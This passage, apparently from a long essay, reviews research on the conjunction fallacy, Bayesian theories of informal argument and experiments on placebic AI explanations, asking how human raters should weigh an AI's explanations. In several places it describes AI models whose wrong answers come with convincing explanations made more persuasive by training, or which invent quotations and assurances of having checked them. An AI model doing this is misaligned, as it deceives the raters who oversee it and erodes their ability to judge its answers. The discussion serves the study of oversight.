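A detail can also make a claim seem likelier by explaining the rest of it. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was again under investigation. Half judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and half judged how likely it was that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second claim is less probable, because he could have had other motives. But 50% of the students who read it ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who read the version without a motive. The researchers found that a motive had this effect when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself, and was not one that people would think of immediately.

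In July 1982 they ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

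As the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody had reason to read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no individual forecaster broke the rule. The two averages can't both be right, and most of the error may be in the lower one. Perhaps the first group didn't think of Poland, while the second group's scenario reminded its members of a real way for relations to collapse. Consistent with this, adding a cause had less effect when people would probably have thought of it anyway. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices 0.36%.

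In another experiment, students misjudged a combined claim more often when its parts were linked. Asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from the probability of the effect given the cause, which is easier to imagine, and don't lower it enough.

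### Do people misread the question?

Many critics have argued that people give a sensible answer to a different question from the one asked. People might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review by the psychologist Katya Tentori, describes experiments that listed this reading as a separate option, which left people little reason to read it into the shorter statement. Fewer people committed the fallacy when they had this option, but most still did.

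The word "probable" is also ambiguous. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. If the question is about mathematical probability, Linda's description is irrelevant, because the more detailed statement can't be more probable whatever she is like. People therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible".

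Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to judge Linda and then to explain the word "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The most common was "possibility", which they count as non-mathematical, though in everyday speech it can mean much the same as probability. Because the students had already judged Linda, some may have been describing how they had answered.

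A second study tested the idea more directly by first having some students rate how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose before they were asked about probability. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 88% to 59%, or from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. However, the students who thought aloud and now ranked the feminist bank teller last had often not discovered the rule. Of the 12 whose reasons fitted Hertwig and Gigerenzer's prediction, 5 mentioned that one group contains the other, and 7 thought that feminists don't become bank tellers.

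Asking for numbers of people has a larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both, nobody broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with their health survey, where 65% of students broke the rule when estimating percentages and 25% when estimating numbers out of 100 men. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

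Hertwig and Gigerenzer think people make fewer errors when asked "how many" because it has a clearer meaning than "how probable". Tversky and Kahneman think that picturing individual people helps us see that one group lies inside another. But part of the difference arises because people make fewer errors when they estimate anything than when they rank it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 of the 70 percentage points between the two formats' usual results to this effect.

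### A joint test by the two sides

Kahneman replied that people do better with frequencies mainly when they can compare both statements. When each person judged only one, the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was still higher than the estimate for "bank tellers". Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups into a larger one, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". When the wording was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", he found no difference between the estimates.

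Hertwig and Kahneman then designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Some also estimated how many belonged to unrelated groups, such as high school teachers. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people and left out the unrelated groups.

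| Average estimate out of 100 | One unrelated group | None | Five, ranked first | 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's clearer wording removed the effect only in the second experiment. Kahneman suggested that people think more analytically about a description when they have nothing to compare it with. But participants in the replication also had nothing to compare it with, and the effect appeared with both wordings, at about half a standard deviation. This is good evidence that an ambiguous "and" doesn't explain the Linda result.

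The result did not replicate for a second character, James, a rebellious artistic type. People estimated how many like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The 2021 participants gave slightly lower estimates for the combination (15.2) than for Republicans alone (18.4). FORRT's atlas lists the replication as mixed. A likely reason is that James's two descriptions were closer in probability. In the replication, the estimates for feminists and bank tellers differed by 49 points, and those for artists and Republicans by 18. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) reviews results from 60 experimental conditions and finds the same pattern, with large errors when one part seems very likely and the other very unlikely, and few errors when the two seem about equally likely.

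### Playing for money

A bet can test whether people misjudge probability without using the word "probable", because the more probable event is always the better bet. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up within 20 rolls. Two of the sequences were RGRRR and GRGRRR, so the choice also had no "and" for students to misread. The second sequence is the first with a green roll in front, so it can't appear unless the first does too. But it has a higher share of greens, which makes it seem more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose it, about as many as when the money was imaginary (62%).

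Economists have been more skeptical of this finding. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives significantly reduced errors about Linda, and that errors fell dramatically when people could consult each other, particularly in groups of three. Tentori's review describes other experiments in which people made real bets on future events. One of these experiments reminded people that both events had to happen for them to win. Errors were less common than in the original studies, but most people still made them. The original wording probably inflated the percentages, but it doesn't account for all of the errors.

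### Support mistaken for probability

Representativeness is a vague idea, and critics complained that it didn't predict when the fallacy would occur. Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori developed a more exact alternative, the *confirmation account*. On this view, people who are asked how probable a claim is tend to report how far the evidence supports it. Evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* when it raises its probability:

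P(h | e) > P(h)

A claim can gain a lot of support and remain improbable. It can also be very probable without getting any support from the evidence. Tentori and colleagues used this to separate the two, as Tentori's review describes. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance, and asked which was most probable:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
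- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

People thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but O.'s degree supports only the lessons. Of those who broke the conjunction rule, 83% chose the music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of those who broke the rule added the ability to ski, and 21% added a driving license.

This is a problem for theories in which people average the probabilities of the parts, because averaging should have made the umbrella more tempting. It is also a problem for the proposal in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that the fallacy comes from random noise in people's estimates.

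But music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella to the description of O that people had just read. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023) varied the relevance of the added detail without changing its probability or support. People committed the fallacy more often when the detail was relevant, so some of the earlier effect may have come from relevance.

Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 people to estimate probabilities in five cases and to rate how strongly the evidence supported each detail. People who rated the support higher were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. But the researchers had chosen only details with support, so their study can't show what happens when a detail has none. Trpin and Hartmann suggest that people judge *explanatory power*, meaning how well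 a claim would explain what they know, rather than support.

Nobody has settled which of these three properties people respond to, and a well-chosen detail will often have all of them. If the confirmation account is even partly right, raters may mistakenly approve an unlikely answer because they correctly judge that the explanation gives it strong support.

### Ten steps at 95%

A step-by-step solution is a long conjunction, because it is entirely right only if every step is. If each of *n* steps has probability *p* of being right, and errors are independent, then

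P(all steps right) = pⁿ

| Number of steps | Each 95% likely to be right | Each 99% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Errors in real reasoning are seldom independent. One misunderstanding can spoil several steps, and for the same error rate per step, more solutions are free of errors when the errors cluster. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors are related. A solution with a wrong step can also reach the right answer by luck, or because the step didn't matter.

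Tversky and Kahneman cite several earlier studies in which people overestimated the probability that several events would all happen. They warn, for example, that when a plan needs a series of likely steps to succeed and could fail in many unlikely ways, people will tend to think success likelier than failure even if the two are equally probable.

Averaging may be one reason. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* cites evidence that people often combine the probabilities of the parts as a kind of weighted average, though Tentori's results show that averaging can't explain everything. If a claim depends on ten independent steps, each 95% likely, the average is 95%, but the probability that all ten are true is 60%. Someone who averaged would overestimate by 35 points without breaking the conjunction rule, since 95% is no higher than the probability of any one step. Studies that count only violations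 of the rule miss such errors.

Averaging would also make a weak step harder to notice among sound ones. Suppose an argument depends on a step that is 50% likely to be right, and the writer adds nine more that are each 99% likely. With equal weights, the average rises from 50% to 94%, but the probability that the whole argument is right falls to 46%.

People make such mistakes even when they have all the numbers. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes a game in which a single player with two blue chips out of ten wins by drawing a blue one. A rival team has one player with two blue chips and another with eight, and both must draw blue. The single player wins 20% of the time and the team 16%. In an earlier study, 29% of adults bet on the team. Only 9% did so when the single player had eight blue chips, but that choice was much easier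 (80% against 16%).

Marshall and Meins found that adults who made this mistake about chips more often also tended to make more mistakes about people like Linda. Thinking aloud reduced the mistakes about people but not about chips. A rater who slows down may therefore stop judging by resemblance but still combine the steps incorrectly. These games involve only two draws, though, and judging ten written steps could be harder or easier.

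How the alternatives are described also affects how likely a claim seems. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* reports that people think an event more probable when the alternative is just that it won't happen than when they see a list of what could happen instead. A worked solution shows one way its answer could be right, usually without mentioning any way it could be wrong.

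### When is a detail evidence?

More detail is not always a reason to trust an answer less, because a detail can be evidence for a claim rather than part of it. A detail is part of the claim if the claim would be false without it. Linda's feminism is part of the claim that she is a feminist bank teller. Her student protests are evidence for that claim, since protesters are more likely than other people to be feminists.

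The same event can play either role. Suppose, using invented figures, that an invasion of Poland has a probability of 1%, and that the superpowers would suspend relations 30% of the time after an invasion and 0.1% of the time otherwise.

- The probability of an invasion and a suspension is 1% × 30% = 0.3%.
- The probability of a suspension, with or without an invasion, is 0.3% + (99% × 0.1%), or about 0.4%.
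- The probability of a suspension once an invasion has happened is 30%.

A forecaster who reads a scenario that includes an invasion has not learned that an invasion has happened, so they should not move their estimate towards the third figure.

A detail's effect on a claim's likelihood is harder to judge when someone else supplies the detail. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that the people judging Linda knew little about her, while the experimenters might have known more. If someone who knows Linda mentions that she is a feminist, that is evidence that she is one. People may also treat the experimenters' details as evidence, a habit that serves them well when speakers give details only if they know them to be true.

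When a rater judges whether a whole worked solution is right, each step is another chance for that claim to be false. Writing out the steps doesn't make the final answer any less likely to be right, though, because a model that needed those steps ran the same risk of error whether or not it showed them.

The steps become strong evidence for the answer when the rater checks them. Suppose a model answers that 17 × 23 is 391 and explains that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and the two add up to 391. A rater can confirm each step in seconds and then doesn't need to trust the model. Checking part of a longer solution also helps. If a rater checks five of ten independent steps and finds them right, the probability that all ten are right rises from 60% to 77%.

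Suppose the model answers that a shop's sales fell because a competitor opened in March, cut its prices and took the shop's two largest customers. A rater without access to the shop's records can't check any of this. The story is less probable than the claim that sales fell, and it supports that claim only if a model would be less likely to produce such a story when sales hadn't fallen, but a language model can write one just as easily whether or not they fell.

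The rater who approved the open-access answer could have looked for its supposed quotations in the passage. Failing to find them would have been a good reason to distrust the rest of the explanation.

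## When is it reasonable to be moved by a circular argument or an expert's word?

People who can't check an explanation still have to decide how much to believe it. Logic textbooks warn against believing a claim because nobody has disproved it, because an authority made it, or because of an argument that assumes its own conclusion. They call such arguments *fallacies*, meaning that they seem good but aren't. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007) that these arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content, and that we can use probability theory to tell which. If so, someone who is moved by an explanation they can't check may be reasoning well.

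### Strength instead of validity

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Rational argument, rational inference*, an overview of this research, points out that validity is a poor guide to which arguments should persuade. "God exists, because God exists" is valid but useless to anyone who doubts that God exists, while most good everyday arguments aren't valid.

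Hahn and Oaksford ask instead how much an argument should change a person's belief. They use Bayes' rule, the formula behind the Bayesian model of jurors. It multiplies the old odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1, so it should not change belief.

The rule separates the strength of an argument from how strongly someone believes the claim after hearing it. If the ratio is 4, someone who starts at 20% should end at 50%, and someone who starts at 80% should end at 94%. They can agree on the argument's strength while still disagreeing about the claim. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, count this as an advantage, because the same argument often persuades one audience and not another.

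### When nobody has found any evidence

An *argument from ignorance* concludes that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. The textbook example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But "This drug is safe, because fifty studies found no side effects" has much the same structure and seems convincing.

Failing to find evidence against a claim supports the claim more strongly when a search would probably have found that evidence if the claim were false. If a drug were harmful, fifty studies would probably have revealed it, so finding no harm in them is good evidence that the drug is safe. Nobody could easily prove that ghosts don't exist, so the lack of a proof is about as likely whether or not they do. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the lack of a proof is little evidence that ghosts exist.

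Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, set out the calculation. If *h* is the initial probability that a drug is harmful, *n* the share of harmful drugs that a test catches and *l* the share of safe drugs that it clears, then

P(harmful | effect found) = nh / [nh + (1 − l)(1 − h)]

P(safe | no effect found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Suppose a test detects 70% of harmful drugs and clears 95% of safe ones, and a drug has a 50% chance of being harmful. If the test finds an effect, the drug is 93% likely to be harmful, but if it finds none, the drug is only 76% likely to be safe. Positive evidence is stronger here because the test misses harmful drugs more often than it flags safe ones. But if five such tests, each independent of the others, all find nothing, the drug is 99.7% likely to be safe.

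To see whether people's intuitions agree, the researchers gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatizing public transport. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a small difference in the predicted direction. The source mattered far more, with arguments from a reliable source averaging 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21.

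Even an argument that goes from "nobody says it isn't" to "it is", as the ghost argument does, can be sound. Suppose a colleague called Smith hasn't said he is *not* coming to a picnic. The organizer learns little from this if nobody has replied yet, but a lot if everyone who isn't coming has said so. In a second experiment with 72 students, the argument that a book was on the shelf because the library catalogue didn't show otherwise received an average rating of 6.2 out of 10. A rater may similarly conclude that there are no objections to an AI's answer because the explanation doesn't mention any, but that is sound only if the model would have mentioned them.

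### Arguing in a circle

A person who doubts a conclusion will doubt a restatement of it just as much, so a purely circular argument should change nobody's mind. Larger circles can be different, because they may include an observation. Compare two arguments:

- God must exist, since the Bible tells us so and God inspired the Bible.
- Electrons exist, because we see tracks in a cloud chamber, and electrons make such tracks.

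In both, the second premise takes the conclusion for granted. But we can observe that the book and the tracks exist, and ask how likely they would be if the conclusion were false. Let *H* be the conclusion, *S* what we observe, and *A* the interpretation of it (that God is behind the book, or that electrons make tracks). Then

P(S | H) = P(S | A) · P(A | H) + P(S | not A) · P(not A | H)

If *H* is false, *A* is impossible, so P(S | not H) is just P(S | not A).

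Suppose a physicist thinks it 90% likely that electrons, if they exist, make visible tracks, and expects to see tracks 90% of the time if they do and 5% of the time otherwise. Seeing tracks then has a probability of 0.815 if electrons exist and 0.05 if they don't, a ratio of about 16. Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that God, if real, would inspire such a book, and an 80% chance that people would have written one anyway. The book's existence then has a probability of 0.9 if God is real and 0.8 if not, a ratio of about 1.1. The ratio would be higher for a reader who thought people unlikely to write such a book unaided. The numbers are invented, but they show how two equally circular arguments can differ greatly in strength.

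People notice circularity mainly by an argument's form. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologist Lance Rips found that judgments of whether an argument was circular depended heavily on whether a claim was repeated within the same line of justification, and very little on whether the claim rested on information that both sides accepted. On the Bayesian account, an argument has force only if it draws on such shared information, so recognizing that an argument is circular doesn't settle how strong it is.

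*Early sensitivity to arguments* reports that three-, four- and five-year-olds, like adults, preferred a speaker who gave a strong argument to one who gave a circular argument. Another task compared a circular argument about a cat's location with no argument at all. Jarrett (2014), in *Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults*, describes the three-year-olds as more skeptical than adults.

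An empty argument can reasonably be less persuasive than no argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, discuss a reference letter that says only that a candidate is punctual and polite. A reader who expects the writer to mention any greater strengths will conclude that there aren't any. Similarly, a rater who expects an AI model to give evidence when it has some should count an empty explanation against the answer. The presence effect of a placebic reason can therefore reasonably be negative, as it was for Cai and colleagues' AI judges when they saw generic filler.

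### An expert's word

An appeal to authority is strong when a doctor recommends a treatment and weak when an anonymous blog does. Hahn, Harris and Corner treat both as reports from a source that may or may not be reliable:

P(report | claim true) = P(report | true, reliable) · P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) · P(unreliable)

The same formula with "false" in place of "true" gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reliable source reports the evidence correctly, and an unreliable one is equally likely to report it whether the claim is true or false. Starting from a belief of 50%, a listener should then end up here:

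| Likelihood ratio of the evidence, if real | Fully reliable source | Source with a 60% chance of being reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 9 | 90% | 74% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 80% |

These figures assume that the evidence is equally good at showing that a true claim is true and that a false claim is false, and that an unreliable source reports it half the time. Under these assumptions, a source of doubtful reliability can never raise the listener's confidence above 80%, however impressive its evidence sounds, because the listener still doubts that the evidence is real. A rater who would find genuine statistics overwhelming should therefore find the same statistics much less persuasive when they come from a model that may have made them up.

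Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine evidence and source in this way. They asked 97 sixth-form students (aged about 16 to 18) how convinced someone should be by claims such as that a drug was safe. Each claim rested on one experiment or fifty, reported in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". Both the number of experiments and the source affected the students' answers, and the number made a bigger difference when the source was *Science*, as the formula predicts.

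A second experiment measured how much 120 undergraduates changed their own beliefs about an energy drink. The strongest message gave statistics about a new ingredient, a weaker one offered praise from athletes, and the weakest focused on the drink's bubbles. The athletes' praise was more persuasive when it came from a consumer watchdog than when it came from the email. The source made no significant difference to how persuasive the statistics were.

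That last result is slightly worrying, because a reader who distrusts the email should distrust its statistics too. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Average belief after the watchdog's statistics was 7.6 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues think this may reflect a limit on how far a partly reliable source can raise belief, though people also tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

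A source can't remove doubts about its reliability by vouching for itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that someone who doubts the conclusion of an argument that relies on the source it defends also doubts its premises. If an AI explanation includes an assurance that the model checked its quotations, a rater who thinks the model might invent quotations has the same reason to think it might invent the assurance.

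### From the message to the messenger

A good explanation can still make its author seem more reliable. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments on this with 1,853 mock jurors. The jurors read about a murder case in which an expert witness testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the defendant's.

In the third experiment, 738 people read either clear, confident testimony or a more casual, hesitant version with "like" scattered through it. The two versions reached the same conclusion on the same basis and were almost equally long. Readers rated the clearer version 6.06 out of 7 for satisfaction, against 5.67 for the other, and rated the witness's expertise 0.35 points higher. There was no sign that this depended on the witness's gender or on whether they had a PhD or only a bachelor's degree.

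The better version had no detectable overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues found an indirect effect through perceived expertise, equivalent to about 12% higher odds of a guilty verdict. But they randomized only the testimony, not jurors' opinions of the witness. Jurors also gave their verdicts before rating the witness, so some may have thought more highly of the expert because they had already decided to convict.

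Participants in the second experiment also judged explanations by their source, finding the same explanation more satisfying when the expert had a PhD. The effect came from the male experts and did not clearly recur in the other experiments.

It can be reasonable to infer expertise from a clear explanation, since people who know a subject can usually explain it better. If reliable witnesses explain themselves clearly 80% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time, a clear explanation should raise a listener's confidence that a witness is reliable from 60% to 80%. In the model above, this would also raise the highest confidence that the witness's evidence could justify from 80% to 90%. But if the listener then finds the explanation clearer *because* it comes from an expert, and trusts the expert more as a result, they have counted the clarity twice.

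### How much should a convincing explanation count?

The same arithmetic applies when a rater sees a convincing explanation of an AI's answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of a model's answers are right. Right answers come with a convincing explanation 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so

new odds = (70/30) × (90/30) = 7

and the probability that the answer is right rises from 70% to 87.5%. A rater who trusts the answer more because of the explanation is right to do so, even without checking a single step.

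Now suppose that wrong answers come with convincing explanations 85% of the time, perhaps because training has made those explanations more convincing. If nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 90/85, or about 1.06, and a convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right to only about 71%.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Wrong answers convincing 30% of the time | Wrong answers convincing 85% of the time |
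|---|---|---|
| Right, with a convincing explanation | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong, with a convincing explanation | 90 | 255 |
| Chance of being right if the explanation is convincing | 87.5% | 71% |
| Chance of being right if it isn't | 25% | 61% |

A rater who keeps using the old ratio will still be 87.5% sure, which is overconfident by about 16 points. If the rater approves every answer with a convincing explanation, discrimination (d') drops from 1.81 to 0.25, although the same rule used to work. Poor explanations also become less useful as a warning, because fewer wrong answers have them.

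People presumably learn mainly from other people how reliably a good explanation indicates a correct answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer usually struggles to make up a detailed case for one, and risks embarrassment if caught. Irrelevant neuroscience may persuade for a similar reason, if people who mention the brain usually know something about it. A rater who never learns which answers were right can't tell when good explanations no longer indicate correct answers as reliably as they used to.

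### When agreement is evidence

The parts of an explanation may also persuade by supporting one another. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used probability models to study when such coherence is evidence of truth. In a simple case, several people independently report that a shop is closed. Suppose that before any reports, the chance that the shop was closed was 10%, and that each person has a 60% chance of being reliable. Unreliable people say "closed" half the time, whether or not the shop is closed.

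| People who say the shop is closed | Probability that it is closed | Probability that the first person is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 60% |
| One | 31% | 23% |
| Two | 64% | 48% |
| Three | 88% | 66% |

When someone reports that a shop has closed, the report makes the closure more likely, but it also makes that person less credible because the news is surprising. If other people report the same thing, their reports restore the first person's credibility, because several unreliable people are unlikely to agree by chance.

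This works only if the reports are independent and each is some evidence on its own. If the second and third people repeat what the first told them, the figures stay at 31% and 23%. If everyone is guessing, their agreement isn't evidence. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately the philosopher Erik Olsson, proved that even when both conditions hold, a more coherent set of statements isn't always more likely to be true, however coherence is measured. The sentences of an AI explanation usually aren't independent, since one model wrote them all to fit together.

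People can combine independent reports well when they are given the numbers. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a 2009 experiment by Adam Harris and Hahn in which police were looking for a body in a city. Participants saw maps of 100 squares, shaded to show where two or three imperfect witnesses thought the body might be. They also learned how sure the police were when the witnesses agreed completely, which indicated how reliable the witnesses were. When the witnesses agreed only in part, the Bayesian formula accounted for 91% of the variation in participants' judgments, and a model that averaged the reports did much worse.

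### Are people really Bayesian?

One objection is that a researcher who can choose the starting beliefs and likelihood ratios afterwards can make almost any rating look rational. Even complete ignorance doesn't determine the starting beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about an urn might give a white ball a probability of 1/2 if the alternatives are "white" and "colored", but 1/3 if they are "white", "red" and "blue". Hahn and Oaksford reply that total ignorance isn't possible, and that with enough evidence people's beliefs will converge from different starting points unless they begin completely certain. This defends Bayes' rule well as a standard for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the experiments tested the rule severely.

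Under the theory, stronger evidence can make either more or less difference when it comes from a reliable source, depending on how convinced the listener already is, so the energy-drink experiment could have fitted the theory with either pattern. Hahn and colleagues also consider the old finding that people who watch someone draw colored chips from a bag change their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that participants may not have fully trusted the experimenter. That is plausible, but without a separate measure of trust, distrust could explain almost any failure to update enough.

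A better method is to ask people for the probabilities. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes how Harris, Hsu and Madsen did this in 2012 with the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler adopted it. Participants judged such arguments on five topics and estimated what share of good and bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions from these estimates accounted for 92% of the variation between topics, with nothing adjusted to improve the fit. But the predictions were tested against five group averages, which can look Bayesian even when individuals don't reason that way. If half the students in the drug experiment had considered only the number of studies and half only the source, the averages would have shown both effects, although no student had combined the two.

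Some critics reject probability as the standard. The philosopher Douglas Walton defends a traditional rule that the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps is at least as strong as its weakest link. If an argument needs ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the rule gives its conclusion at least 95% support, even though the chance that all ten steps are right is only about 60%. The rule is therefore too generous to long explanations.

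Finally, people's judgments may follow Bayes' rule without their calculating anything. Hahn and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that their theory describes which judgments are reasonable, and that psychologists still need an account of how people reach them. A person who believes that good explanations usually come with right answers will make much the same judgments as someone who calculates, as long as this is true. If wrong answers become more convincing, and only the person who calculates learns the new rates and adjusts, their judgments will differ.

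## Do AI explanations work by being there or by what they say?

A rater who has learned that good explanations usually come with right answers responds to what an explanation says. A rater who habitually approves anything with reasons attached responds only to its presence. Both approve more answers when a model explains itself. To tell them apart, an experiment also needs a group who get an empty or unrelated explanation. The total effect then splits into the presence effect and the content effect, in that order:

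real − none = (empty − none) + (real − empty)

Few experiments on AI explanations have all three groups, and those that do have measured different outcomes.

### A salad for lunch

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first experiment of its kind, modelled on the copying-machine study. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked each to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and whose least favourite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

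Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out a diet, and how certain each recommendation was.

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
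| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The presence of an explanation seems to account for nearly all of the effect. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because their groups were so small. Comparing the group given empty explanations with the group given none, Fisher's exact test gives p = .005 for the difference in trust and p = .09 for the difference in salads.

However, even the empty explanations contained a promise that following the recommendation would give "the best result" because the algorithm had calculated it. The appeal to the algorithm adds nothing, but the promise is a reason to choose the salad. All four people in this group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Three others said they knew about the promise but put her tastes first. These people had read and weighed the text, so its content, rather than its mere presence, may explain the four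 salad choices.

### Chess and pensions

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, expected almost any coherent explanation to satisfy people more than none. They taught online workers two chess tactics through practice puzzles. When a worker made a mistake, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group got only the move. A second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

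The groups, each with 29 to 35 people, did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant. If anything, people who got no explanations were the most satisfied with the assistant. The abstract states as a finding that most explanations increase satisfaction, but the survey doesn't support this. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

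They scored each puzzle as

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. In the test, the average was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Useful explanations beat empty ones (p = .024) but did not significantly beat none. These averages leave out 163 of the 371 test attempts, which were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

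The same researchers used a larger sample and an easier subject in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 people, in three groups of 63, to choose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security pensions. After each practice problem, everyone saw the best age. An empty explanation added that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while a useful one was "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later".

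In the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant (p = .003). People who had received useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people who had received none, but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = .07). The researchers could also rule out a difference in average error of more than half a year between empty explanations and none.

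Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty. The two groups' ratings differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the data narrowly ruled out a difference as large as half a point on the seven-point scale (p = .048).

It is less clear whether people enjoyed empty explanations more than none. People who got no explanations couldn't rate them, so the groups can only be compared on satisfaction with the practice session. The group with empty explanations was not significantly more satisfied than the group with none (p = .61). Its average fell between those of the other two groups. The reported p-values imply that it was about 0.17 standard deviations above the group with no explanations and 0.23 below the group with useful ones. These figures are compatible with either a small presence effect or no effect.

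In both experiments the AI's recommendations were always right, and participants didn't have to decide whether to believe them. The results are therefore evidence about satisfaction and learning, but provide little evidence about whether people accept an AI's recommendations.

### Wrong explanations instead of empty ones

Other researchers have compared misleading explanations with no explanation. This can show that a bad explanation persuades, but not whether it persuades by its presence or its content, since the two conditions differ in both.

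Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw what they believed were an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of the people also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations. For each one, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and had ChatGPT use it to justify the prediction.

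Spillner and colleagues say that people given explanations followed the AI less, but the difference is tiny. Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. On average, people in each group switched on 8% of the songs where the AI disagreed with them. The group given explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people across both groups answered the trust questionnaire.

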